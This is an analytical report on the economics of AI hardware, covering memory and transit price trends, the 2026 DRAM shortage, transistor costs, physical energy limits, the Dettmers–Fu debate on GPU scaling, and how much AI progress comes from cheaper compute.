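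The decline appears to have slowed soon after 2010. ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015) cites data from the research firm TeleGeography showing that median prices across major markets fell by an average of 14 per cent a year from 2012 to 2015. Transit in London still cost $1.00 per Mbps in 2015, well above DrPeering's American projection. Boudreau's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026) reports an average fall of 17 per cent a year since 2023, but only 11 to 13 per cent in hubs such as London, New York and Singapore. The lowest price on offer held steady at 3 cents. TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2025* shows a similar slowdown for long-distance circuits, whose prices fell by 18 per cent a year between 2017 and 2020 and by 13 per cent a year over the next three years.

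None of this holds back AI that works with text very much. At 3 cents per Mbps, a carrier's customer who kept the line full could move the 15 GB example model for about a seventh of a cent, excluding the cost of the local connection, and a text answer is far smaller than the model. There is also no sign of a general shortage. *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that capacity between countries grew by 23 per cent in 2026, the same as its four-year average. The much shorter connections between chips in a data centre, and between each chip and its memory, do hold AI back.

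### The memory wall

The price of a GPU includes its memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size per dollar grew 6 to 11 per cent a year for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs between 2007 and 2025, depending on the type of memory and whether the sample included all the chips or only the fastest of each year. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew 5 to 8 per cent a year. The table lists these rates with the other price records, with each fall in price converted to the yearly increase in what a dollar buys.

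| What a dollar buys | Period | Increase a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM capacity | 1957–2018 | 56% | AI Impacts |
| DRAM capacity | From 2010 | 14–18% | AI Impacts |
| Hard-disk capacity | 1981–2010 | 67% | The Mary Sue |
| Hard-disk capacity | 2010–2018 | 19–23% | The Mary Sue, HumanProgress |
| Internet transit | 1998–2010 | 58% | DrPeering |
| Internet transit | 2023–2026 | 20% | Boudreau |
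| GPU memory size | 2007–2025 | 6–11% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 2007–2025 | 5–8% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| GPU 16-bit arithmetic | 2007–2025 | 41% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

AI Impacts adjusted its prices for inflation and the others appear not to have, but a correction of two or three percentage points would not close the gap between the last two rows. Over 18 years, arithmetic per dollar grows nearly 500-fold at 41 per cent a year, while bandwidth per dollar grows only fourfold at 8 per cent.

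After Nvidia adopted HBM in 2016, memory bandwidth on the GPUs that used it grew 27 per cent a year and memory capacity 32 per cent. But GPUs with HBM cost so much more that bandwidth and capacity per dollar improved far less. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, rose 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make. The price per gigabyte of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, fell 46 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

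Engineers call the widening gap between processor speed and memory speed the "memory wall". William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term in 1995, and *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) restates their argument. Suppose a processor finds 80 per cent of its data in a small, fast memory on the chip and fetches the other 20 per cent from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, DRAM alone determines how long the job takes, and a faster processor makes no difference.

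Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips rose 30-fold. To run at peak speed, a processor at the end of that period therefore had to do about 600 times as much arithmetic on each byte from memory as one at the start. To see how this affects language models, they timed BERT and GPT-2, which are similar in size, on an Intel CPU. BERT processes a whole passage at once. GPT-2 writes one token at a time and took much longer, even though the two needed a similar number of operations.

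For someone running a model alone, a forecast based on FLOP/s per dollar will be far too optimistic. Bandwidth per dollar is a better guide, but it is somewhat pessimistic because it leaves out the gain from storing parameters in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 lets the same bandwidth carry four times as many parameters, and Gholami and colleagues report that this usually reduces accuracy only slightly when running a model. Spread over 18 years, a fourfold gain adds about 8 per cent a year, which would bring the total to around 16 per cent a year. But going below 4 bits is much harder, so most of that gain will not recur.

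Cerebras and Groq tried to get around the memory wall by building chips with large amounts of fast memory on the chip itself instead of using DRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew this memory, and both companies had to add DRAM later. Ma and Patterson favour stacking flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM, which they estimate would give about ten times the capacity of HBM at a similar reading speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold a model's fixed parameters but not the constantly changing record of a conversation.

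### The shortage of 2026

The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard type of DRAM, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Sixteen gigabits is 2 GB, so the price per gigabyte went from $4.35 to $24, a factor of 5.5. If prices normally fall by a fraction d each year, the number of years of progress undone is:

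years = ln(5.5) / −ln(1 − d)

The answer is 10.5 years at the 15 per cent a year that AI Impacts found for the period since 2010, and about 13 years at 12 per cent.

This is probably an underestimate, because prices had started rising before October 2025. The $8.70 chip already cost 54 cents per gigabit. TechRadar quotes MS Hwang of Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, who puts earlier DRAM prices at 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and the October 2026 price at about $2, a seven- to tenfold increase. That is equivalent to 12 to 18 years of progress. TechSpot quotes the computer scientist Daniel Lemire calling the rise a "historical anomaly" and reports that prices have returned to 2007 levels, which fits the upper end of that range.

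Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose even more. PC Gamer's *RAM spot prices are down by 5%* gives $3.20 for a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip in March 2025 and $74.10 about a year later. This 23-fold increase shows how desperate some buyers were, but contract prices better reflect what large buyers paid.

The usual explanation for higher DRAM prices is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, point out that HBM is made on the same production lines as ordinary DRAM and earns higher profits. The three main manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, moved capacity to HBM, which left less for other memory. Stocks were already low, and Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* reports that they fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December.

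This explanation was enough in January 2026, when analysts expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 54 to 116 per cent over the year, depending on the manufacturer. Counterpoint reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, though manufacturers shipped only 4 per cent more memory, so the average price had risen about 4.5-fold. HBM's share of that revenue fell. Counterpoint attributes much of the extra demand to AI agents, which do a lot of their work on ordinary servers with ordinary DRAM. By then, AI companies were competing directly for this memory with the makers of phones and personal computers, whose shipments fell about 20 per cent.

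The shortage has also made AI servers more expensive, which lowers compute per dollar. Tom's Hardware's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, citing the Financial Times, reports price increases of 20 to 30 per cent for servers with GPUs. Servers with CPUs and a lot of memory doubled or tripled in price. A rise of 20 to 30 per cent cancels six to nine months of progress at the 41 per cent annual rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for GPUs.

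Some sellers raised prices after customers had already signed contracts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* describes a lawsuit by XTX, a trading firm, which had agreed to buy servers from Dell for about $549 million. XTX says Dell then asked for another $62 million to $70 million because components had become more expensive. Dell disputes the claims.

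### A cycle or a break in the trend

Memory has always swung between shortage and glut, and there is good reason to treat the present shortage as another swing. Prices have risen far more than the cost of making a chip plausibly could have, and manufacturers have kept the difference. Samsung made a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Profits that large encourage companies to build factories, and the new supply eventually lowers prices. After the previous peak in 2018, server memory fell from about $1 per gigabit to the 20 to 30 cents that Hwang gives for the time before the present rise.

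But new factories take years to build, and estimates of how long the shortage will last differ. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028. SK Hynix's chief financial officer expects it to last through 2030. SK Hynix benefits when customers believe this, since it sells them long contracts, but it has also sold all its DRAM through 2029. Peter Shu, chairman of the memory company Transcend, expects prices to level off soon but thinks they are unlikely to fall.

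Forecasts of supply and demand suggest that 2028 is too early for a return to normal. Counterpoint expects production capacity to grow 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 per cent a year. Kim Dong-won, an analyst at KB Securities, expects demand to grow 25 per cent in 2027 and supply only 18 per cent, enough to meet about 70 per cent of what large customers want. If demand grew another 25 per cent in 2028, the gap would be about as wide as it was in 2026, even with the new factories. Prices would then fall only if AI companies bought less or other buyers stopped trying to buy.

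TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that this shortage differs from earlier ones because AI companies care less about price. Buyers used to rely on informal agreements, but some now sign contracts for up to five years and pay 25 to 30 per cent in advance. These contracts could keep prices high after supply recovers. They could also cause the next glut by financing factories for demand that never arrives, which is roughly how earlier memory booms ended.

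The surge therefore looks like an unusually large cycle, while the lasting break in the trend came around 2010. If prices went back to falling at the rate seen since then, 12 to 15 per cent a year, DDR5 would not drop from $24 a gigabyte to its October 2025 price until between 2037 and 2040. It would get there sooner only if prices collapsed, as they have after past shortages. Ma and Patterson expect ordinary DRAM to resume its long decline in price and HBM to keep getting more expensive. If they are right, a collapse would help people buying memory for their own computers more than it would help buyers of AI chips.

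## Manufacturing costs, physical limits and how much further chips can improve

Predicting how much cheaper computing can get requires looking at why its price has fallen. For most of the industry's history, the main reason was that each new generation of factories made transistors cheaper, but that may no longer be true.

### The cost of a transistor

Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, usually 300 millimetres across, and charge customers by the wafer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, keeps its prices private, so the available figures are press estimates. They put a wafer from its newest process, called 2 nm, at about $30,000, compared with $18,000 to $20,000 for the previous process, 3 nm. Reports of the gain in density, the number of transistors in a given area, range from 15 to 23 per cent. Dividing the ratio of the prices by the ratio of the densities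 gives the cost of a transistor on the new process relative to the old one:

lowest estimate: ($30,000 / $20,000) / 1.23 = 1.22

highest estimate: ($30,000 / $18,000) / 1.15 = 1.45

A transistor therefore costs 22 to 45 per cent more on the newer process, if the same share of chips works. To match the older process's cost per transistor, TSMC would have to lower its price to between $20,700 and $24,600 a wafer. It may eventually do so, since a new process is most expensive when few factories can run it.

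Some engineers think transistors stopped getting cheaper long before this. Zvi Or-Bach, founder of the chip technology company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the 28 nm generation, introduced around 2011, would be the last to lower the cost per transistor. His company develops stacked chips, which look more attractive if shrinking transistors no longer cuts costs. At a 2023 chip conference, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost per transistor had been roughly flat since 28 nm. This timing matches the consultancy estimate that a transistor was cheapest in 2011.

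Intel disagreed, saying in 2017 that its cost per transistor was still falling on its 14 nm and 10 nm processes. That was partly a forecast, and the 10 nm process arrived years late. Intel was also describing what it cost to make its own chips, whereas Or-Bach and Shah were mainly concerned with companies that pay a contract manufacturer. A better objection is that newer transistors switch faster or use less energy, so a buyer gets more computing even at the same price per transistor.

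This dispute currently matters little for AI chips, because the wafer accounts for a small part of their price. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one wafer, so even at $30,000 a wafer, the silicon for each would cost $500. If half the chips were defective, each working chip's silicon would cost $1,000, or 4 per cent of the H100's $26,000 price. The rest covers memory, packaging, research and profit. A 45 per cent rise in the cost of transistors would add only a few hundred dollars, though it would matter more if competition brought prices closer to manufacturing costs.

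Industry roadmaps do not project a return to rapid shrinking of transistors. Names like "3 nm" no longer describe any dimension of the chip, and in the 3 nm generation neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites the 2022 edition of an industry roadmap that expects this spacing to fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, density would rise 1.6-fold in 15 years, or about 3 per cent a year, compared with 41 per cent a year under Moore's two-year doubling. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* lists two further Nvidia designs, Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028, but a new design does not require smaller transistors.

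Keeping Moore's law going has also taken more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could employ. They found that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research effort grew about 7 per cent a year over roughly four decades to keep the rate of progress constant. If effort stopped growing and the pattern held, the rate of progress would halve about every ten years. The pattern might not hold for AI chips, because much of their recent improvement came from changes in design, which Bloom and colleagues did not measure.

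### What can improve without cheaper transistors

Designers can still make better use of the transistors they have. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, attributes the success of specialised chips to doing more arithmetic for each memory access and devoting less to control, the circuitry that determines which operation comes next. Patel and Chen (2025), in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution*, write that advances in computing that were faster than Moore's law have been important to AI's progress.

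Figures from Ho and colleagues can be used to estimate how many more transistors a chip uses than its arithmetic requires. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and can perform about 540,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle, or about 148,000 transistors per operation. A bare 16-bit multiplier might need only 4,800. Even if just a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the minimum. Designers could not remove all of the excess, because a chip also has to store numbers and move them to the multipliers. A more specialised chip also runs fewer kinds of program, which is a risk for a buyer who does not know what AI models will look like in five years.

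Lowering precision offers less room for further gains. Chips have already gone from 16 bits per number to 8 and then 4, so only two halvings remain before each number is a single bit. Models also tend to lose accuracy below 4 bits. Even the earlier steps gave less than the specifications imply. Baseten notes that 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 is twice as fast as 16-bit and halves the data to be moved, but does not simply double a model's speed.

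Manufacturers can also join several pieces of silicon in one package. A single piece cannot be much larger than the H100's 814 square millimetres, because the machine that prints the circuits covers only a limited area at a time, so Blackwell joins two. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, the package performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, compared with 10¹⁵ for an H100. Each piece is only about 25 per cent faster than an H100, so most of the gain comes from using two.

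Joining chips in one package raises compute per dollar only if it saves money elsewhere, because the buyer pays for each chip. It can do so because small chips are less likely to contain a defect, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, and because data travels faster inside a package than between separately packaged chips. Stacking the chips shortens the wires further but makes it harder to remove heat from the middle of the stack. Manufacturers can repeat both techniques over several generations, though each generation is harder to power and cool.

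Lower profit margins could have a larger effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, and say that power costs are becoming comparable to the cost of making such hardware. If an H100 does cost about $3,000 to make, selling it at cost would multiply compute per dollar by nearly nine. That equals about six years of progress at the 41 per cent a year measured for Nvidia's GPUs, but it could happen only once. It would also leave Nvidia no money for research, so the realistic gain is smaller. The memory shortage of 2026 has had the opposite effect, making each chip more expensive to build.

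Owners could also keep chips longer. A chip that runs for eight years instead of five performs 1.6 times as many operations for the same purchase price. Keeping chips longer makes more sense when new chips improve slowly, because old ones then fall behind more slowly. This too is a one-time gain, and it ends when the chip wears out or its electricity costs more than its output is worth.

Lower precision, lower margins and longer use can each raise compute per dollar, but they cannot keep it growing. The gains from specialisation are also partly one-off, because a chip can drop a general-purpose function only once, although designers can specialise chips again when AI methods change. Lasting growth would require either cheaper transistors or a continuing series of new ideas like these.

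### The least energy a computation can use

Even free chips would need electricity, and physics limits how little. In 1961, Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The chip's surroundings have to absorb the lost disorder as heat, and the least heat that can do this is:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but their estimate has much larger uncertainties than this.) An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's limit.

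Practical chips cannot get close to that limit. If the energy barrier between 0 and 1 were only kT ln 2 high, heat alone would keep flipping the bit. Reliable storage needs 10 to 100 times as much energy, and an operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a tighter limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips:

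energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

They chose a plausible range for each term.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare multiplier, up to one with heavy overheads |
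| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | Today's value, down to a tenth of it |
| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About five times the spacing of the gates |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

The lower end of the range for switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier, a simple circuit that needs about 300 transistors, of which typically only a tenth switch at any moment. Wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per metre stayed the same from 2007 to 2022, so Ho and colleagues treat a tenfold cut as optimistic. Voltage has the greatest effect because energy use depends on its square, but at very low voltages a transistor's on and off states are barely distinguishable. Ho and colleagues also checked leakage, which had ended the rise in clock speeds, and found it negligible because newer transistor shapes leak far less.

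Sampling at random from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation should need about 16 times as much energy. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the improvement could range from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

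Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance per watt rose 55 per cent a year for the fastest Nvidia GPU of each year between 2007 and 2025. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate of the physical limit, a 207-fold improvement on the H100, about 12 years after the H100's release in 2022. But the 55 per cent includes the one-time jump to Tensor Cores. The B300, released three years after the H100, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and draws about 1,100 watts. It is only 1.45 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 13 per cent a year. At that rate, the 207-fold improvement would take more than 40 years. The physical limit is therefore not what is slowing improvement now.

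The estimate also assumes that chips keep working in the same basic way. A CMOS transistor loses nearly all its stored energy each time it switches. Reversible, or adiabatic, circuits would recover most of it and could in principle go below the limit, but they would need a substantial redesign. Ho and colleagues also exclude analogue computing, optical connections and designs that calculate inside the memory.

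### A ceiling on compute per dollar

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, combines progress in hardware with investment and automation. Spending on research improves chips until they reach a limit, which users of the model can change. Suppose the limit is 10²³ FLOP a year for each dollar of hardware. An H100 at its 2023 price of $30,000 gives the present value:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year / $30,000 ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar

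Compute per dollar could then grow 100,000-fold, or 16.6 doublings. That would take 29 years at 49 per cent a year, Epoch's estimate for AI chips since 2023, and 37 years at 37 per cent. At 24 per cent, roughly the long-run rate without the gains from lower precision and Tensor Cores, it would take 54 years.

This calculation leaves out electricity, which becomes the main cost long before chips reach the ceiling. At 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, a dollar's worth of hardware performing 10²³ operations a year would use about 96 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $9.60 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that point, cheaper chips would make almost no difference to the total cost.

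Adding the cost of electricity gives a lower ceiling. An H100 that runs at full speed for five years performs 1.6 × 10²³ operations and costs about $33,000 including power, so a dollar buys 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the central estimate of the efficiency limit, a dollar of electricity alone buys 10²² operations. If electricity stayed at the same price, operations per dollar could therefore rise by a factor of about 2,200, or 11 doublings. That would take 19 years at 49 per cent a year, or 24 years at 37 per cent.

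The ceiling of 10²³ is more plausible for 4-bit operations, since a dollar of electricity buys 1.7 × 10²³ of them at the limit. But the starting point should then be a 4-bit figure too. The GB300 performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, and Epoch's price-performance figures imply that it costs roughly $40,000, so it performs about 10¹⁹ operations per year per dollar. Starting from that figure removes more than three of the doublings.

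Both versions assume that growth continues at a constant rate until it suddenly stops, but improvement usually slows as a technology nears its limit, so neither is a forecast of when progress will end. Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest that each doubling would also need more research than the last, which is another reason to expect slowing. Cheap solar power or reversible circuits would raise the limit. The calculation does show that physics still allows a thousandfold improvement or more, so an argument that computing is about to stop getting cheaper has to be based on engineering or financial limits.

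### Dettmers: GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made such an argument in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do everything people can. Dettmers is best known for methods that let models run with fewer bits per number, so he knows the limits of lower precision well.

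Dettmers starts from the difficulty of moving data. A processor has to bring numbers together before it can do arithmetic on them, and larger memories are slower because their contents are further away. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data. Dettmers says a manufacturer could easily build a chip with ten times the computing power of today's, or far more, but that memory could not supply it with numbers fast enough for it to be useful. Ho and colleagues' energy figures are consistent with this. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much.

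Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers could add only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, HBM, a unit that moves data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. He says that his research identified the best 4-bit formats, that manufacturers have already adopted them, and that further changes would trade speed for memory or the reverse. Racks of connected GPUs can still improve, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

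Finally, Dettmers argues that steady improvement in models takes exponentially more computing. While GPUs were also improving exponentially, developers could pay for this by increasing their spending roughly steadily. If GPUs stop improving, spending has to grow exponentially, which he expects to become physically infeasible after "maybe one, maybe two more years."

### Testing the claim against prices

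Dettmers's claim about 2018 conflicts with Epoch's price data, which show compute per dollar rising 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. He could answer that this figure counts 4-bit arithmetic, which he regards as the last feature of its kind. The first three features on his list also cannot explain gains made after 2018, because Nvidia had added them by 2017.

A fairer test starts with the V100 of 2017, which already had all three, and counts only 16-bit operations. The V100 performed 1.25 × 10¹⁴ of them per second, and the GB300 performs about 18 times as many. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. If the V100 cost the same as the P100, performance per dollar rose 3.3-fold over eight years, or 16 per cent a year. If it cost twice as much, the gain was 6.5-fold, or 26 per cent a year. So performance per dollar kept improving even without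 lower precision, but at around half the headline rate.

At 16-bit precision and late-2025 prices, the GB300, one of the newest chips, delivers about 1.5 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Compared with an H100 at its higher early-2023 price, it delivers about 1.8 times as much, a gain of about 25 per cent a year.

Dettmers's case is stronger on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a rack of 72 GB300s performs 1.08 × 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per second, 50 per cent more than a rack of the earlier GB200s, but both racks have a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. The extra arithmetic would not speed up a model that was limited by memory bandwidth on the older rack. The newer rack does hold about 50 per cent more memory, so it can serve more or longer conversations at once.

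Memory has also improved over a longer period. Each GPU in these racks has 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and a GB300 costs about 1.5 times as much as an H100. Bandwidth per dollar is therefore about 1.55 times as high, a gain of 16 per cent a year over the three years between the two chips. That is slow compared with the growth in peak arithmetic, but faster than the 5 to 8 per cent a year measured since 2007. The calculation uses prices from before most of the 2026 memory shortage.

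Dettmers's prediction about racks is harder to dismiss. Connections inside a rack carry data about eight times as fast as those between racks, according to *Token economics* (2026), a blog post on the cost of running models, so designers want as many GPUs as possible in each rack. The number connected within a rack rose from 8 with Hopper, the H100's generation, to 72 with Blackwell, and the blog post gives about 500 or more for Rubin. The move to 72 mostly required a new layout, but the move to 500 requires much denser cabling, and the racks' weight, power supply and cooling are all at their physical limits. Another sevenfold increase after Rubin therefore looks unlikely. But the increase planned for Rubin is about as large as the one before it, so racks could still be improved when Dettmers wrote.

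### How much scaling is left

Training systems have grown through both faster chips and larger numbers of them, and *Slowdown After 2028* makes it possible to separate the two.

| Training system | Chips | 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier models of 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

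Total computing power rises 11-fold between 2024 and 2026, but each chip is only 2.5 times as fast. The rest of the increase comes from buying more than four times as many chips, and the newer chips also cost more each. Dettmers is therefore right that recent scaling has depended mainly on rapidly growing budgets, but wrong that this is new. The number of chips also quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, when chip speed was growing faster.

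Budgets cannot keep growing at that rate for long. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Dettmers gives a similar date but predicts something closer to a stop. If spending levelled off, better chips would still increase training compute by perhaps 25 per cent a year at constant precision.

The limit does not yet look physical either. Epoch AI counts 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold, which together contain about 3.5 million GPUs, about eight times as many as planned for Abilene. No single developer could easily assemble them for one training run, because they belong to many companies that use them for other work, but that obstacle is financial. Dettmers's two-year forecast runs to the end of 2027, so the events of 2026 cannot settle it, but hardware growth shows no sign of the stop he predicted for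 as early as the end of 2026.

### Fu: present chips are badly under-used

Dan Fu, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He also works at Together AI, which rents out GPUs and runs open-weight models. He leads the team there that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a GPU. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could therefore get much more out of existing chips.

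Raising utilisation in training from 20 to 40 per cent would double the useful computing per dollar, which equals two years of progress at 41 per cent a year. Reaching 75 per cent, the top of the range reported for earlier training runs, would equal nearly four years. Even full utilisation would give only a fivefold gain, so using the spare capacity Fu describes is a one-time improvement, like the features on Dettmers's list.

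Low use of a chip's arithmetic capacity is much weaker evidence of waste when the chip is running a model, because memory bandwidth limits how much arithmetic it can do unless it serves many users at once. Dettmers makes the related point that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many users. He thinks better software could give smaller operators the same efficiency, so the two largely agree on this.

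Fu's figures also support part of Dettmers's argument. Earlier training runs reportedly used 30 to 75 per cent of peak performance. If recent large runs use only 20 per cent, buyers have not been able to use some of the increase in peak performance, and price records based on it overstate progress. The comparison is loose, because recent models have different designs that need more time to move data between chips.

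Dettmers and Fu disagree more sharply about 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers counts it as a gain the industry has already made, while Fu counts training with 4-bit numbers as one still to come. Dettmers is right about the hardware, since Nvidia already sells chips that do 4-bit arithmetic. But most of the benefit for training could still be to come if developers learn to use 4-bit numbers without making their models worse. A GB300 is about six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, so the gain could be large.

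Fu's other main point is that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models available in December 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had barely come into use. A plateau in those models would therefore be weak evidence of what the new hardware could do. Dettmers partly inferred a hardware limit from the models of 2025 when he called that year's improvements from scaling unimpressive, and Fu's point is a sound objection to that inference. But the lag does not show that the next chips will be much better.

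The two also debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers one of the hardest programming tasks. If so, the software that wastes so much of each chip could improve faster than it did when only a few specialists could write it. Dettmers also urges people to use agents, so he seems to find present models useful despite his pessimism about hardware.

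In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that many twofold gains in models, kernels and chips can multiply to 100, well beyond Fu's fivefold limit. As an example, he says DeepSeek shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. Such a gain is possible because Fu's limit applies to a fixed number of operations, and a redesigned model can need fewer. But much of the gain would then be progress in algorithms, and also counting it as better hardware would count it twice.

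## Statistical estimates of how much AI progress comes from cheaper hardware

Researchers often use effective compute to avoid counting one gain as both better hardware and better software. Effective compute is the number of operations a system uses, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms relative to some earlier date. *GATE*, Epoch's economic model, measures it in effective FLOP. If today's methods need a third of the operations that last year's needed for the same result, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP by last year's standard.

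### Dividing the growth into parts

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes the falling cost of training mainly to better price-performance in hardware and more efficient algorithms. The size of the largest training runs also depends on how much developers spend and how long they let a run continue. Putting these together:

growth in effective compute = growth in compute per dollar × growth in spending and run length × growth in algorithmic efficiency

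If the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates, and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold, roughly the rate for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, then spending and run length must supply the other factor of 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6. With algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total have to be worked out from logarithms:

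cheaper hardware: ln 1.4 / ln 15 = 0.34 / 2.71 = 12%

spending and longer runs: ln 3.6 / ln 15 = 1.27 / 2.71 = 47%

better algorithms: ln 3 / ln 15 = 1.10 / 2.71 = 41%

On this scale every doubling counts the same, wherever it comes from. That suits AI fairly well, because test scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, at least until the scores approach the maximum.

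The threefold figure for algorithms is the least certain input, and published estimates go as high as 60-fold. The table shows how the shares change.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Cheaper hardware | Spending and longer runs | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 10% | 37% | 53% |
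| 16-fold | 80-fold | 8% | 29% | 63% |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 6% | 22% | 72% |

Hardware's share is small in every row, and changing the assumed growth in compute per dollar makes little difference. With threefold algorithmic progress, hardware's share is 8 per cent if compute per dollar grows 24 per cent a year, and 15 per cent if it grows 49 per cent.

The fivefold growth in training compute is becoming harder to check because developers of closed models seldom publish how much compute they use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses the figure to estimate how fast algorithms improve, lists compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. There are no reliable public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the shares describe earlier years.

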